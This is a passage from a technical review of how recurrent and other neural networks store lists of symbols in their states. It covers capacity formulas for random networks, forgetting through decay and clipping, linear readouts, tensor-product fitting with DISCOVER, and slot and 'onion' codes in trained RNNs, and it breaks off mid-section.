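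Frady and colleagues worked out the best forgetting time for analog inputs, and the same calculation works for symbols. If s is the sensitivity the reader requires, the best τ is 2N/(e s²), and the network can then recall items from up to half that many steps back, or N/(e s²). In the example, this means L ≈ 0.996 and a reach of about 128 steps, which is 1/e of the 349 letters the network could hold if it started empty. Much of the difference comes from items too old to read, which still contribute 37 percent of the noise variance.

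Shrinking doesn't increase the total information when the list is finite and the state starts empty. Frady and colleagues go further and say that raising L towards 1 always improves the sensitivity, but their formula implies this only for the older half of the list. A little shrinking makes the latest items clearer, because it reduces the noise from the earliest ones.

Current linear recurrent language models also let their states decay, but with many decay rates instead of a single L, as *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) describes. In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified Mamba layer with one decay rate. The layer had to recall whether a given vector had appeared earlier with the label +1 or −1. Without decay, the error rate after ℓ random vectors of length d is about G(−√(d/(ℓ − 1))), which approaches chance, one half,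 as the input gets longer. With decay, the distance over which recall works grows as τ log(d/τ), provided that τ is much smaller than both d and the input length. The random network follows the same law, since solving its formula for K gives roughly (τ/2) ln(2N/(τs²)).

Tong and colleagues also found that decay affects what a layer learns. When each vector usually kept the same label from one example to the next, strong decay made the layer memorise the usual labels first and learn to look labels up later, even when the state had ample room. A trained network may therefore recall poorly even when its memory is not full. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) explains that decay fades old content without correcting it, and that the delta rule adds this correction.

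### Saturating neurons

Neurons with a limited range forget even if the weights don't shrink the state. One example uses bipolar code vectors, a permutation for R, and a rule that clips every component to the range from −κ to κ. Each new item adds +1 or −1 to every component, so the components follow random walks within this range. A component at κ that receives another +1 stays at κ, and a component at κ − 1 would also end up there, so the state no longer records which value the component had before.

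After a long stream, each neuron in the clipped network is equally likely to hold any integer from −κ to κ, so its variance is κ(κ + 1)/3. With shrinking weights, the variance levels off at 1/(1 − L²). Frady and colleagues set these two variances equal to find the clipped network's forgetting time, which is about (2/3)κ² steps. Clipping at ±12 gives 103 steps when calculated without the (2/3)κ² approximation, close to the 99.5 steps for L = 0.99, and each neuron has only 25 possible values.

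Tanh, which levels off gradually instead of abruptly, has no such formula, so Frady and colleagues estimated its variance numerically. Once they had matched the forgetting times, all three kinds of network had very similar accuracy, no matter how far back in the stream the input was.

Matching the two mechanisms' noise works because it roughly matches their signal too. With shrinking weights, an item's signal summed over all later steps is 1/(1 − L), which is about twice the limiting variance when L is close to 1. With clipping, the sum is about (2/3)κ², again twice the limiting variance. The main difference is in timing, with clipping losing a little more of each item in the first few steps and a little less later.

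Clipping also saves storage. The most storage-efficient clipped networks used about 4 to 6 bits per neuron and held about 0.08 bits of readable information per bit of storage.

### Noise and network size

If each neuron also adds random noise of variance σ² at every step, this noise accumulates and decays just as the stored items do. It multiplies the total noise variance by 1 + σ²/V, where V is the variance of the code vectors' components. Noise as strong as the code (σ² = V) therefore halves the number of items a well-adjusted network can read, but that number still grows in proportion to N.

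This growth depends on increasing the forgetting time as the network gets larger. If L stays at 0.99, increasing N from 10,000 to 100,000 extends the reach only from 96 steps to about 210, because each tenfold increase in N adds the same number of steps. Adjusting L to suit the larger network extends the reach to about 1,280 steps.

For saturating neurons, the forgetting time can grow in proportion to N only if the range κ grows in proportion to √N. This explains an apparent conflict with Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), who found that the memory of networks with saturating neurons cannot exceed the order of √N. Frady and colleagues point out that this limit applies to neurons with a fixed range, whereas they let the range grow while the noise stays the same. If the noise grew in proportion to the range, capacity would no longer be proportional to N. Scaling down the code vectors within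 a fixed range doesn't help, because the same noise then corrupts each item more.

### Storing numbers instead of symbols

Some inputs are analog, meaning that they are real numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. If the network receives D numbers at each step, it multiplies each by its own random code vector and adds the results to the state. A list of M steps then stores MD numbers. A dot product that reads out one of them picks up crosstalk from all the rest, so with no forgetting the signal-to-noise ratio, measured as a ratio of variances, is

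r ≈ N/(MD).

Clean-up can't help here, because any real number could be the right answer.

If the stored numbers are independent and Gaussian, each readout gives ½ log₂(1 + r) bits. Multiplying by MD and dividing by N gives log₂(1 + r)/(2r) bits per neuron. This rises as r falls and approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, as r approaches zero. The figures below are for 10,000 neurons.

| Numbers stored | Signal-to-noise ratio r | Correlation of stored and read values | Bits per number | Total bits |
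|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.995 | 3.33 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 7,180 |

The network approaches 0.72 bits per neuron only when it stores a very large number of values, each almost pure noise when read individually. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, it stores just 0.033 bits per neuron.

On an endless stream of inputs, the network has the same limit of 0.72 bits per neuron, but some of that information is about inputs that have faded below the quality the user requires. Even when the required quality is very low, the usable part is at most 0.46 bits per neuron.

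### The Wiener readout

The simple readout compares the state with one code vector at a time and ignores the overlaps between code vectors. Researchers in reservoir computing usually fit the readout by linear regression instead. This gives the Wiener filter, the linear readout with the smallest mean squared error. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, applied it to a network that receives one number per step and whose weight matrix is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a constant below one.

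A two-item example shows how a different readout vector can remove crosstalk. Suppose code vectors a and b have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, and the state is αa + βb. The simple readout for α, which takes the dot product of the state with a, gives α + 0.3β, where 0.3β is crosstalk. The vector u = (a − 0.3b)/0.91 has a dot product of 1 with a and 0 with b, so using it instead gives exactly α. Unbinding vectors make retrieval from a tensor product representation exact in the same way.

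The Wiener readout does this for all the stored numbers at once by multiplying each code vector by the inverse of the state's covariance matrix. If the neurons are noisy, it cancels only part of the crosstalk, because cancelling the overlap between nearly parallel codes would amplify the noise.

Exact cancellation requires linearly independent code vectors, so it is possible only when MD is at most about N. Above this limit, Frady and colleagues found that the Wiener readout does no better than the simple one. Below it, the Wiener readout does much better for analog inputs. The network can store nearly N numbers at many bits each, and only neuronal noise limits their precision. The Wiener readout requires inverting a large matrix, which took over 14 hours for a network of 8,000 neurons.

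For symbols, the gain depends on the size of the alphabet. A linear readout has to allow for every symbol in every position, so a list of M symbols from an alphabet of D counts as MD numbers. With 500 neurons and 5 symbols, the condition MD = N allows 100 items, while the simple readout can handle about 24 at 1 percent error. With 27 symbols, the condition allows only 18 items, and the simple readout can already handle 17. Kleyko and colleagues' comparison of decoders also found that regression helped with an alphabet of 5 symbols, but less as the alphabet grew.

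Frady and colleagues give these idealised limits for networks without neuronal noise, in bits per neuron:

| Input and readout | List, starting from an empty state | Endless stream |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, simple readout | about 0.5 | about 0.3 |
| Symbols, Wiener readout | 1 | 1 |
| Analog, simple readout | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Analog, Wiener readout | unlimited | unlimited |

Even with unlimited precision, the network can accurately recall only a limited number of inputs. White and colleagues scored how well it recalls the input from k steps earlier, with 0 for no memory and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. They proved that without noise, the scores for all k add up to exactly N. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) gives N as the upper limit for state-space models too, so they face the same trade-off between accuracy and length of memory. Some forgetting helped even with very little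 noise. In White and colleagues' network of 400 neurons, memory reached furthest back when L was about 0.99, because at higher values distant inputs interfered with recent ones.

Frady and colleagues also tested whether learned codes would outperform random ones. They used backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to adjust the code vectors and the readout of a network of 500 linear neurons, while keeping the recurrent weights fixed. The task was to identify the symbol that had arrived K steps earlier. Accuracy rose during training until it matched that of the Wiener readout with random codes, then plateaued. For larger alphabets, the simple readout did as well as either. So for this task, learning the codes gave no improvement over fitting a good readout to random codes. But the symbols were random and the recurrent weights were fixed, so there were no patterns in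 the data to learn, and training couldn't change how the network marked position.

### When an item cannot be decoded

If a decoder fails to find an item in a hidden state, the item may be gone, crosstalk may be hiding it, or the decoder may be poor. An experimenter who controls the inputs can usually tell which.

One can check whether an item is gone by running the network on two streams that differ only in that item and comparing the final states. If the states are identical, or differ by much less than the noise, no decoder can recover the item. Clipping can make the two states exactly equal. With shrinking weights and no noise, the difference gets smaller at every step but reaches zero only through rounding, so whether an old item is gone depends on numerical precision.

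If the states do differ, the next test is to feed the network the item alone, followed by empty steps, and apply the same decoder. If the decoder recovers the item here but not from the full stream, that would point to crosstalk. If it fails even on the lone item, that suggests the decoder is wrong, perhaps because it uses the wrong code vector or looks in the wrong position. Saturating neurons behave differently when the state is nearly empty, so for them it is better to average the states from many full streams that share only the item in question, which averages out the crosstalk.

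A decoder can also become outdated when the network changes. When White and colleagues deleted neurons from their network, its memory capacity dropped substantially with the old readout weights, but much less after they retrained the readout.

More elaborate decoders aren't always better. Kleyko and colleagues found that explaining away, which subtracts the other guessed items, did worse on clipped states than the readout it started from, because the subtraction relies on items simply adding up. When they added strong noise to states built from small alphabets, the simple readout was the first to rise above chance. If the inputs are correlated, successful decoding can also give a misleading picture of what the state has kept. In ordinary text, a decoder can often guess a missing letter from its neighbours, even if the state has lost it.

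Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, ran tests of this kind on 15 language models. The task was to judge whether each letter in a stream matched the letter a set number of positions earlier. The models often answered yes when the matching letter was at a nearby but wrong position. Forgetting could not explain these errors, because the models were transformers, which can look back at their whole input.

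For matches two positions back, the typical model's outputs barely distinguished true matches from these lures, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 1.00, so the information was present but the model was not using it. Gong then halved the part of the activations that identified each of the other letters. Performance improved in 42 of 43 combinations of model and distance, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference, so interference was a major cause of the errors. The intervention requires knowing the correct position, so it can test for interference but can't be used to fix the model.

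## Networks trained to copy and reverse lists

A symbolic description of a network's state is true by construction for a random network but not guaranteed to hold for a trained one. To find out whether training produces the same kind of structure, researchers started with tasks that require a network to store the symbols it read and their order, such as copying or reversing a short list.

The usual network for these tasks has an encoder, which turns the list into a single state vector, and a decoder, which produces the output from that vector alone. In most of the early experiments, both were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that learn how much of their old state to overwrite at each step. If such a network correctly turns Q, M, Z into Z, M, Q, the state vector passed to the decoder must contain the whole list in some form.

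### Fitting a formula to the state

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced a way to test hypotheses about that form. The method now goes by the name DISCOVER and has four steps:

1. Train the network on its task, freeze its weights, and record the encoder's state for each list.
2. Choose the fillers and roles. The fillers are simply the symbols in the list, while the roles are a hypothesis about how the network marks position.
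3. Find filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix W and a constant vector b that bring W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b as close as possible to the recorded states, as measured by mean squared error.
4. Compute this formula for new lists, feed the results to the original decoder in place of the encoder's states, and count how often the whole output is correct.

The last step gives the substitution accuracy. The decoder gets no further training, so the formula's vectors have to work with weights trained with the real encoder. The squared error alone would be harder to interpret, because even a small error could be in a direction that affects the decoder's output.

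In 2026, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to networks whose states have 64 components. Their filler and role vectors have 20 components each, so each outer product has 400 entries, which W compresses to 64. With 21 roles, the formula has about 27,000 adjustable numbers and has to match 50,000 training states, which contain 3.2 million numbers in total. W is essential, because when McCoy and colleagues left it out for a reversing network in 2018, substitution accuracy never rose above 0.1 percent.

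DISCOVER works in the opposite direction from a probe, a small model trained to read particular information out of a state. A probe can succeed even if that information is a small part of the state, whereas DISCOVER has to reconstruct everything the decoder relies on. Probes can also use tensor products. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses them to read out the position on an Othello board.

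The main choice left to the experimenter is the role scheme. These are the five schemes from the 2026 experiments, applied to the list Q, M, Z, C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Wickelroles | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
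| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

A bidirectional role gives the number of letters before and after the filler. Wickelroles, which Wayne Wickelgren proposed in 1969, identify a letter by its two neighbours. The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so it corresponds to the hypothesis that the state contains no information about order.

Once the experimenter has chosen a scheme, the formula is quite restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for example, the states have to satisfy

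state(Q, M, Z) − state(Q, S) + state(V, S) = state(V, M, Z),

because Q and S cancel out on the left-hand side. Nothing in the design of a GRU, which applies nonlinear functions at every step, forces its states to obey such an equation.

### How the task shapes the roles

The 2018 networks had a state of 60 components and processed lists of up to six digits. The table gives the substitution accuracy for ordinary GRUs, averaged over five training runs. Interleaving takes symbols alternately from the start and end of the list, so Q, M, Z, V, R becomes Q, R, M, V, Z.

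| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The best one-way scheme matches the order in which the decoder must produce the symbols, which starts from the left for copying and from the right for reversing. Interleaving requires symbols from both ends of the list.

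The random network's roles are positions counted from the end of the list, so right-to-left roles would fit it exactly. The reversing GRU has a similar code, but the copying GRU's code fits left-to-right roles, which imply that a digit contributes the same vector to the final state however many digits follow it. Training has therefore given the copying GRU a code in which later inputs leave the contributions of earlier ones roughly unchanged.

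McCoy and colleagues extended the experiment to lists of up to six letters and to four architectures: a GRU, a multilayer perceptron that takes in the whole list at once, a standard Transformer, and a "bottleneck" Transformer. The Transformer is the architecture behind most large language models. Its encoder produces a separate vector for each letter, and its decoder can access all of them, so each vector may need to hold only one letter. This makes the standard Transformer a weak test of how a network combines several items, so they added the bottleneck version, whose decoder can access only the vector at the first position.

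Each of the four architectures was trained ten times on each of three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving), and all five role schemes were fitted to each of the 120 networks, for a total of 600 fits. Bidirectional roles worked well for all 12 combinations of architecture and task. Their average substitution accuracy was 0.973 for the bottleneck Transformer trained to reverse lists and above 0.99 for the other 11 combinations. The lowest accuracy among the ten GRUs trained to reverse lists was 0.9998. How well the one-way schemes fit depended on the task, as it had in 2018, with some exceptions.

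Bidirectional roles did better than Wickelroles in every case, even though there were only 21 bidirectional roles and 729 Wickelroles. Having more roles gives a scheme more vectors to adjust, which might raise its score regardless of the network's code. Wickelroles can't distinguish some lists, such as AABAAA and AAABAA, which contain the same letters between the same neighbours, but such lists are too rare among random letters to account for most of the difference. Comparing left-to-right with right-to-left roles is cleaner, because both schemes have six roles and identify every list uniquely. On the same reversing networks, left-to-right roles scored 0.06 and right-to-left roles scored 0.99.

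Sorting serves as a control, because the correct output doesn't depend on the order of the input. In the 2018 results, the bag of words did almost as well on sorting networks as any other scheme, though it failed completely on the other three tasks. The 2026 results were similar, so DISCOVER does not find order in every network that processes lists.

The sorting networks also fitted the formula less well. In 2026 no role scheme scored above 0.935 for the GRU or 0.871 for the standard Transformer, although both sorted more than 99 percent of lists correctly. The formula therefore leaves out some of what their decoders use. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may have only a rough version of the structure, or may mix several kinds of role. For most architectures, bidirectional roles still did better than the bag of words, so the state kept some information about order even though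 the task didn't need it.

The clearest failure in 2018 was with networks that read and decoded the list in both directions. They copied only 83 percent of lists correctly, and no role scheme scored above 0.18. McCoy and colleagues then combined different encoders and decoders, including ones that process the list as a tree, and found that the decoder largely determined the roles. When an ordinary encoder fed a tree decoder, roles based on tree position scored 0.88 and left-to-right roles 0.05. When a tree encoder fed an ordinary decoder, bidirectional roles scored 0.87 and tree roles only 0.53. This makes sense if training pushes the encoder towards the representations the decoder can most easily use.

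### Sentences and commands

In the same paper, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to four published sentence encoders: InferSent, Skip-thought, SPINN and a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. These have no decoder that reproduces the sentence, so the researchers trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors and checked how often the classifiers gave the same answers for the fitted vectors.

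On three of the four classification tasks, no scheme was clearly better than the bag of words. The fourth task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Here tree roles raised agreement for SPINN from 58 to 76 percent, and left-to-right roles raised it for InferSent from 71 to 77 percent. For Skip-thought, agreement stayed at about 37 percent with every scheme.

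A test with analogies found some further sensitivity to order. Consider the equation

"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know".

The equation holds with left-to-right roles because both sides reduce to "now" in third place. It fails with right-to-left roles because adding "now" changes the role of every earlier word. McCoy and colleagues built equations for each role scheme and measured how far apart the two sides were. All four encoders did worst on the bag-of-words equations, so word order affects their vectors.

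McCoy and colleagues conjecture that these vectors are a bag of words plus some incomplete structure. The sorting control suggests that the training task may be the cause. A model can do well at judging whether one sentence follows from another while ignoring word order, so training on such a task may do little to make an encoder store structure.

Choosing roles by hand becomes harder as the task becomes more complicated. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) had a second network learn them. It reads the input and assigns each word a mixture of 50 role vectors, with a penalty that pushes it towards one role per word. They tested it on a GRU trained on SCAN, a small artificial language of commands. The GRU translated 98.5 percent of test commands correctly, turning "jump opposite left", for example,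 into two left turns and a jump. The hand-made role schemes scored at most 44 percent, while the learned roles scored 94.8 percent, or 92.4 percent when each word had to have exactly one role.

The second network, which learns to assign the roles, receives the whole command before assigning any, so a formula that looks simple could depend on a very complicated choice of roles. Soulos and colleagues therefore examined the assignments. The network used only 16 of its 50 roles, and 47 handwritten rules exactly predicted its assignments for 98.7 percent of the 20,910 possible commands. One role occurs only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after", which reverses the order of the two actions. Most of the others mark a position within one half of the command, such as the last word of that half.

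Soulos and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of rules is far from elegant and suggest that this inelegance may help explain why such networks often fail on commands unlike those in their training data. Learned roles did not reveal convincing structure in the four sentence encoders either.

### Changing one letter in the state

Replacing the whole state shows that the formula as a whole captures what the decoder needs. Soulos and colleagues also tested the parts separately by editing a single role-filler pair, which they called "constituent surgery". Suppose a reversing network has read Q, M, Z. With bidirectional roles, the fitted formula says that

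state(Q, M, Z) ≈ b + W(Q ⊗ r₀₂) + W(M ⊗ r₁₁) + W(Z ⊗ r₂₀),

where r₂₀ is the role vector for a letter with two letters before it and none after. To change Z to U, the experimenter takes the network's real state and computes

new state = state(Q, M, Z) − W(Z ⊗ r₂₀) + W(U ⊗ r₂₀).

The decoder should then produce U, M, Q instead of Z, M, Q. The edit can change every component of the state, and the experimenter calculates it without running the encoder on Q, M, U.

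Deleting Z would take more work because the experimenter would also have to change the roles of Q and M. In the shorter list, Q has one letter after it instead of two, and M has none instead of one. With left-to-right roles, subtracting Z would be enough.

McCoy and colleagues made 1,000 edits to test their letter networks, and the GRUs, multilayer perceptrons and bottleneck Transformers responded correctly almost every time. They left out the standard Transformers because changing a letter there would mean overwriting a whole vector. In the SCAN network, Soulos and colleagues swapped words such as "opposite" and "around". When a swap would change the roles of other words under their rules, they updated those roles too. The output usually matched the edited command, even after several swaps in a row.

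For the letter networks, this success follows partly from the good fit. If the formula closely reproduces the states for both Q, M, Z and Q, M, U, then subtracting one pair from the first state and adding the other must give something close to the second state. The edits are more informative when the fit is imperfect, because the real state also contains whatever the formula missed, and the edit leaves that part unchanged.

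A successful edit also doesn't show that the network builds each pair of letter and position from reusable parts. A network could instead have an unrelated vector for each pair and add up the ones it needs. An experimenter who knew those vectors could still subtract one and add another.

### Pairs left out of the fit

The ordinary DISCOVER fit cannot rule out this possibility either. With 26 letters and 21 roles there are 546 pairs, and filler and role vectors of length 20 are almost long enough to give each pair an independent vector. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by hand-building a network's encoder with a random, unrelated vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted the encoder well, although the encoder had no systematic binding.

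They therefore left some letter-position pairs out of the fitting data and tested whether the formula could predict them. A never appeared as the first of six letters, B never as the second, and so on up to F as the sixth. They applied the same restriction counting from the right. If the network binds letters to positions by a consistent rule, the vector for A can be fitted from lists with A in other places, the role vector for first place can be fitted from lists that start with other letters, and the formula can combine the two. If each pair has an unrelated vector, the fitting data contain no information about A in first place.

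A network can sometimes answer correctly without binding. In the list A, M, C, D, Q, W, suppose that A, C and D are in withheld positions. If the decoder places M, Q and W correctly and the state indicates that the other letters are A, C and D, there are 3! = 6 ways to arrange those three, so a random guess is right one time in six. In general, the baseline for n withheld pairs is 1/n!, which is 1 for one pair, 1/2 for two, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. A list with one withheld pair therefore can't test binding, since the last letter can only go in the last free place.

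The formula failed completely on withheld pairs for the network with unrelated vectors, but succeeded for a second handmade network whose encoder was a true TPR. When larger numbers of pairs were withheld, average accuracy was well above the baseline for 11 of the 12 combinations of trained architecture and task, although accuracy varied widely between runs for some combinations.

The exception was the standard Transformer trained to interleave. It had scored 1.0 on B and E, the letters that McCoy and colleagues had set aside for choosing the settings of the fit, so the failure may depend on the particular letters and positions, or on the training run. Each vector in a standard Transformer also probably holds only one letter, so this result is little evidence of how networks combine several letters.

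For some networks, the result depended on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. With two withheld pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.97 for the interleaving bottleneck Transformer and from 0.77 to 0.98 for the copying GRU. The multilayer perceptrons scored 1.0 without it. The penalty can help the fit find a regular code in the network's states, but it can't create one there, as the failure on unrelated vectors confirms.

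Only the fit excluded these pairs. The networks were trained on every letter in every position, so the test shows that their codes are regular, but it doesn't show that they would handle a new combination correctly. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. One possible explanation is that training makes the code regular only for the combinations it covers.

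### What a good fit leaves open

A good fit cannot show which VSA a network uses, and in practice the choice can make little difference. In the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues replaced the outer product in the formula with an elementwise product for a reversing network with right-to-left roles. With vectors of length 60, substitution accuracy was 0.992, compared with 0.988 for the outer product. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code in small GRUs that marks position by magnitude instead of direction. Even this code could in principle fit, with role vectors that differ only in length.

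Low scores should also be interpreted cautiously. When McCoy and colleagues used circular convolution, right-to-left roles scored 0.96 but bidirectional roles only 0.07. Bidirectional roles can imitate right-to-left ones, so a solution scoring 0.96 must have existed, but the fitting procedure failed to find it.

For the same reason, the success of bidirectional roles doesn't show that every network tracks both ends of the list. The reversing GRUs probably rely mainly on the count from the right, since right-to-left roles alone did nearly as well. McCoy and colleagues recommend simplifying the fitted formula until its accuracy drops, which could check this, but they did not do it. An earlier experiment on a reversing network did part of this check by varying the length of the role vectors. Accuracy rose from 0.67 with five components to 0.99 with six, then levelled off. These lists have six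 right-to-left positions, and six role vectors need at least six components to be linearly independent.

The formula describes only the state at the end of the list. It does not explain how a GRU, which has no operation that computes an outer product of a letter and a position, produces that state. Soulos and colleagues proposed studying how the state changes from one word to the next, for example between "jump right" and "jump right twice".

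These results also don't explain how the networks store so much in so few neurons. By the formula for random networks, a state of 64 neurons holding six letters from an alphabet of 26 has a sensitivity of √(64/6), or about 3.3. At that sensitivity, a simple dot-product readout would get about 88 percent of the letters right, and all six letters in only about 45 percent of lists if the errors were independent. The trained GRUs got virtually every list right. Their codes may interfere less than random ones, or their decoders may remove crosstalk better, but substitution accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

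## Recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence

Two groups of researchers have studied how recurrent networks store a sequence in their state and later read it back to repeat it. One group describes networks in which items move through a row of slots, each with its own directions in the state. The other found that very small gated networks store every item along the same directions and mark each item's position by the size of its representation.

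### Items that move from slot to slot

Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks without gates, whose update is

h(t) = tanh(A h(t − 1) + B u(t)).

Here h is the state, u is the input, and A and B are the recurrent and input weights. A third matrix, C, maps the state to the output. In the main task, the network receives eight vectors, each with eight entries that are +1 or −1. The input then stops, and the network must output the eight vectors in order, over and over.

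The theory sets the tanh aside and writes the state as

h = Ψ₁v₁ + Ψ₂v₂ + … + Ψ₈v₈,

where v_k is the vector stored in slot k and Ψ_k is a matrix whose eight columns are the directions reserved for that slot. Karuvally and colleagues call the slots "variable memories". A single neuron takes part in many slots, so its activity looks meaningless. But the 64 directions form a new set of axes, and the coordinates along them are simply the stored numbers.

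At each step, the recurrent weights copy the contents of every slot to the slot below and the contents of slot 1 to the top slot. The network writes new inputs into the top slot and reads its outputs from there. With three slots and the inputs a, b, c:

| Step | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 (top) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a | empty | empty | a |
| Read b | empty | a | b |
| Read c | a | b | c |
| First output | b | c | a |
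| Second output | c | a | b |
| Third output | a | b | c |

In three other tasks, the network fills the top slot with a combination of the stored vectors instead of a copy of slot 1.

This code is similar to the random network's. Applying A 8 − k times to the top slot's directions gives the directions for slot k, so the recurrence marks an item's age as repeated shifts do. But here eight applications bring an item back to where it started, and the slots are linearly independent, so a linear readout has no crosstalk. This requires one dimension for every stored number. The slots also serve as roles, so the state is a linearly transformed TPR.

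The follow-up, *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2024), describes the same mechanism as a wave. In a plot of slots against time, each input forms a diagonal band that runs from slot 8 down to slot 1. The wave is hidden because a plot of the individual neurons shows no such pattern.

Keller, Welling and colleagues had already built waves into a network in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023). They set the initial recurrent weights so that each neuron passed its activity to its neighbour. They compared this network with one whose weights started as the identity matrix, which leaves activity where it is. Both had to reproduce ten symbols after a delay. The wave network still did so perfectly after 480 steps, while the other lost accuracy after about ten steps.

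Keller and colleagues saw no waves in the comparison network, even after sorting its neurons by when they were most active. But sorting can't rule out a wave that runs along mixtures of neurons, which is the kind Karuvally and colleagues found.

### Computing the slots from the weights

The method for finding the slots works mainly from the trained weights:

1. Take the pseudoinverse of the output matrix C, which gives the directions that C reads. These are the directions of the top slot.
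2. Multiply them by A once to get the directions of slot 7, twice for slot 6, and so on.
3. Remove any part that lies along directions in which A shrinks the state, since activity there soon dies out.
4. Run the network, subtract the slots' activity from its states, and use principal component analysis to find axes for what is left.

Multiplying a state by the pseudoinverse of the slot matrix gives the contents of every slot. Applying the same change of axes to the weight matrix A shows which slots feed into which others. In the repeating task, each slot copies to the one below, and slot 1 feeds into slot 8. In one of the other tasks, the rewritten weights also show that the network had dropped dimensions that were no longer needed.

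The second step can go wrong when the network starts computing before all the slots are full. For example, if each new vector should be the sum of all the stored ones, the recurrence adds a partial sum to the top slot after the first input, so repeated multiplication by A gives directions that mix several slots. Repeating a sequence avoids this because slot 1 stays empty until the last input arrives. Karuvally and colleagues also warned in 2023 that small errors in the pseudoinverse can make the slots unreadable even when the network appears to use the predicted mechanism.

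### How well the slots account for trained networks

Karuvally and colleagues tested the theory without relying on the computed slots by comparing the eigenvalues it predicts with those of trained networks. An eigenvalue describes what a matrix does along a particular direction. Its magnitude gives the growth or shrinkage at each step, and its angle gives the rotation. Eight slots that pass vectors of eight numbers around a loop have eigenvalues at eight equally spaced angles, with eight eigenvalues at each angle. A change of axes leaves eigenvalues unchanged, so a trained network that uses this mechanism should have the same ones.

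Karuvally and colleagues (2024) approximated each trained network by a linear one near a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. They compared only the angles of the eigenvalues with the predicted ones, because tanh stops the state from growing without limit even if some magnitudes are above 1. For networks with 128 neurons trained to repeat, the average error was 0.0005 radians, while neighbouring predicted angles are about 0.79 radians apart. They reported 32 combinations of task, network size and training settings, and could make the comparison in 24, where the average error never exceeded 0.0152 radians. In the other eight, the trained matrix had a different rank from the predicted one, so the error figures leave out the cases where the theory fits worst.

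The close match is also less surprising than it looks. A linear network that repeats any list of eight such vectors forever must have the predicted eigenvalues, because its outputs return to their starting point every eight steps for all 64 stored numbers. In such a network, the slots are a way of labelling the state by its next eight outputs. The main finding is therefore that networks with a tanh at every step behave almost linearly on these tasks.

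Some trained networks were exceptions to the linear theory. Repeating eight vectors of eight numbers takes 64 dimensions, which is all that a network of 64 neurons has. Such networks still got 97 percent of the outputs right, but their recurrent matrices had the wrong rank. Another network was trained to repeat 16 vectors of five numbers, which needs 80 dimensions in the linear theory. It had only 63 eigenvalues near the required magnitude, and rewriting its states in terms of slots did not make them readable.

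Karuvally and colleagues infer that this network used a nonlinear code. This is possible because the inputs were always +1 or −1, and one real number can encode more than one such value. They don't work out what the code was.

### Three hypotheses about small gated networks

Csordás and colleagues did work one out, for GRUs on a somewhat different task. Their networks read a list of one to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30, followed by a marker, and then had to output the list once. At each output step, the network received its own previous output as input. The smallest networks, with 48 neurons, got the whole list right 95 percent of the time. Networks with 64 neurons did so 97 percent of the time, and larger ones were practically perfect.

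The researchers first hypothesized that each position has its own subspace, a separate set of directions that acts like a slot. To test this, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the dimensions for chosen positions from one list's state into another's. If the hypothesis was right, copying the second position's dimensions from the state for V, R, S into the state for Q, M, Z should make the network output Q, R, Z.

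The second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. That would suit a network that receives its own outputs as input, because after producing Q it could look up the pair that begins with Q. The network would need another mechanism to handle repeated symbols.

The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. A GRU updates its state by

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) ⊙ h(t − 1) + z(t) ⊙ c(t),

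where c(t) is the proposed new content and z(t) contains a gate value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. In a network with 1,024 neurons, different gates closed sharply at different positions, so that each group of neurons froze with a particular symbol in it. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together. Each later symbol therefore entered the same neurons at a smaller size. Csordás and colleagues call the result an "onion" representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to get at the next.

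They tested this by editing one symbol at a time. To replace the symbol at position j, they computed

new state = state + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old).

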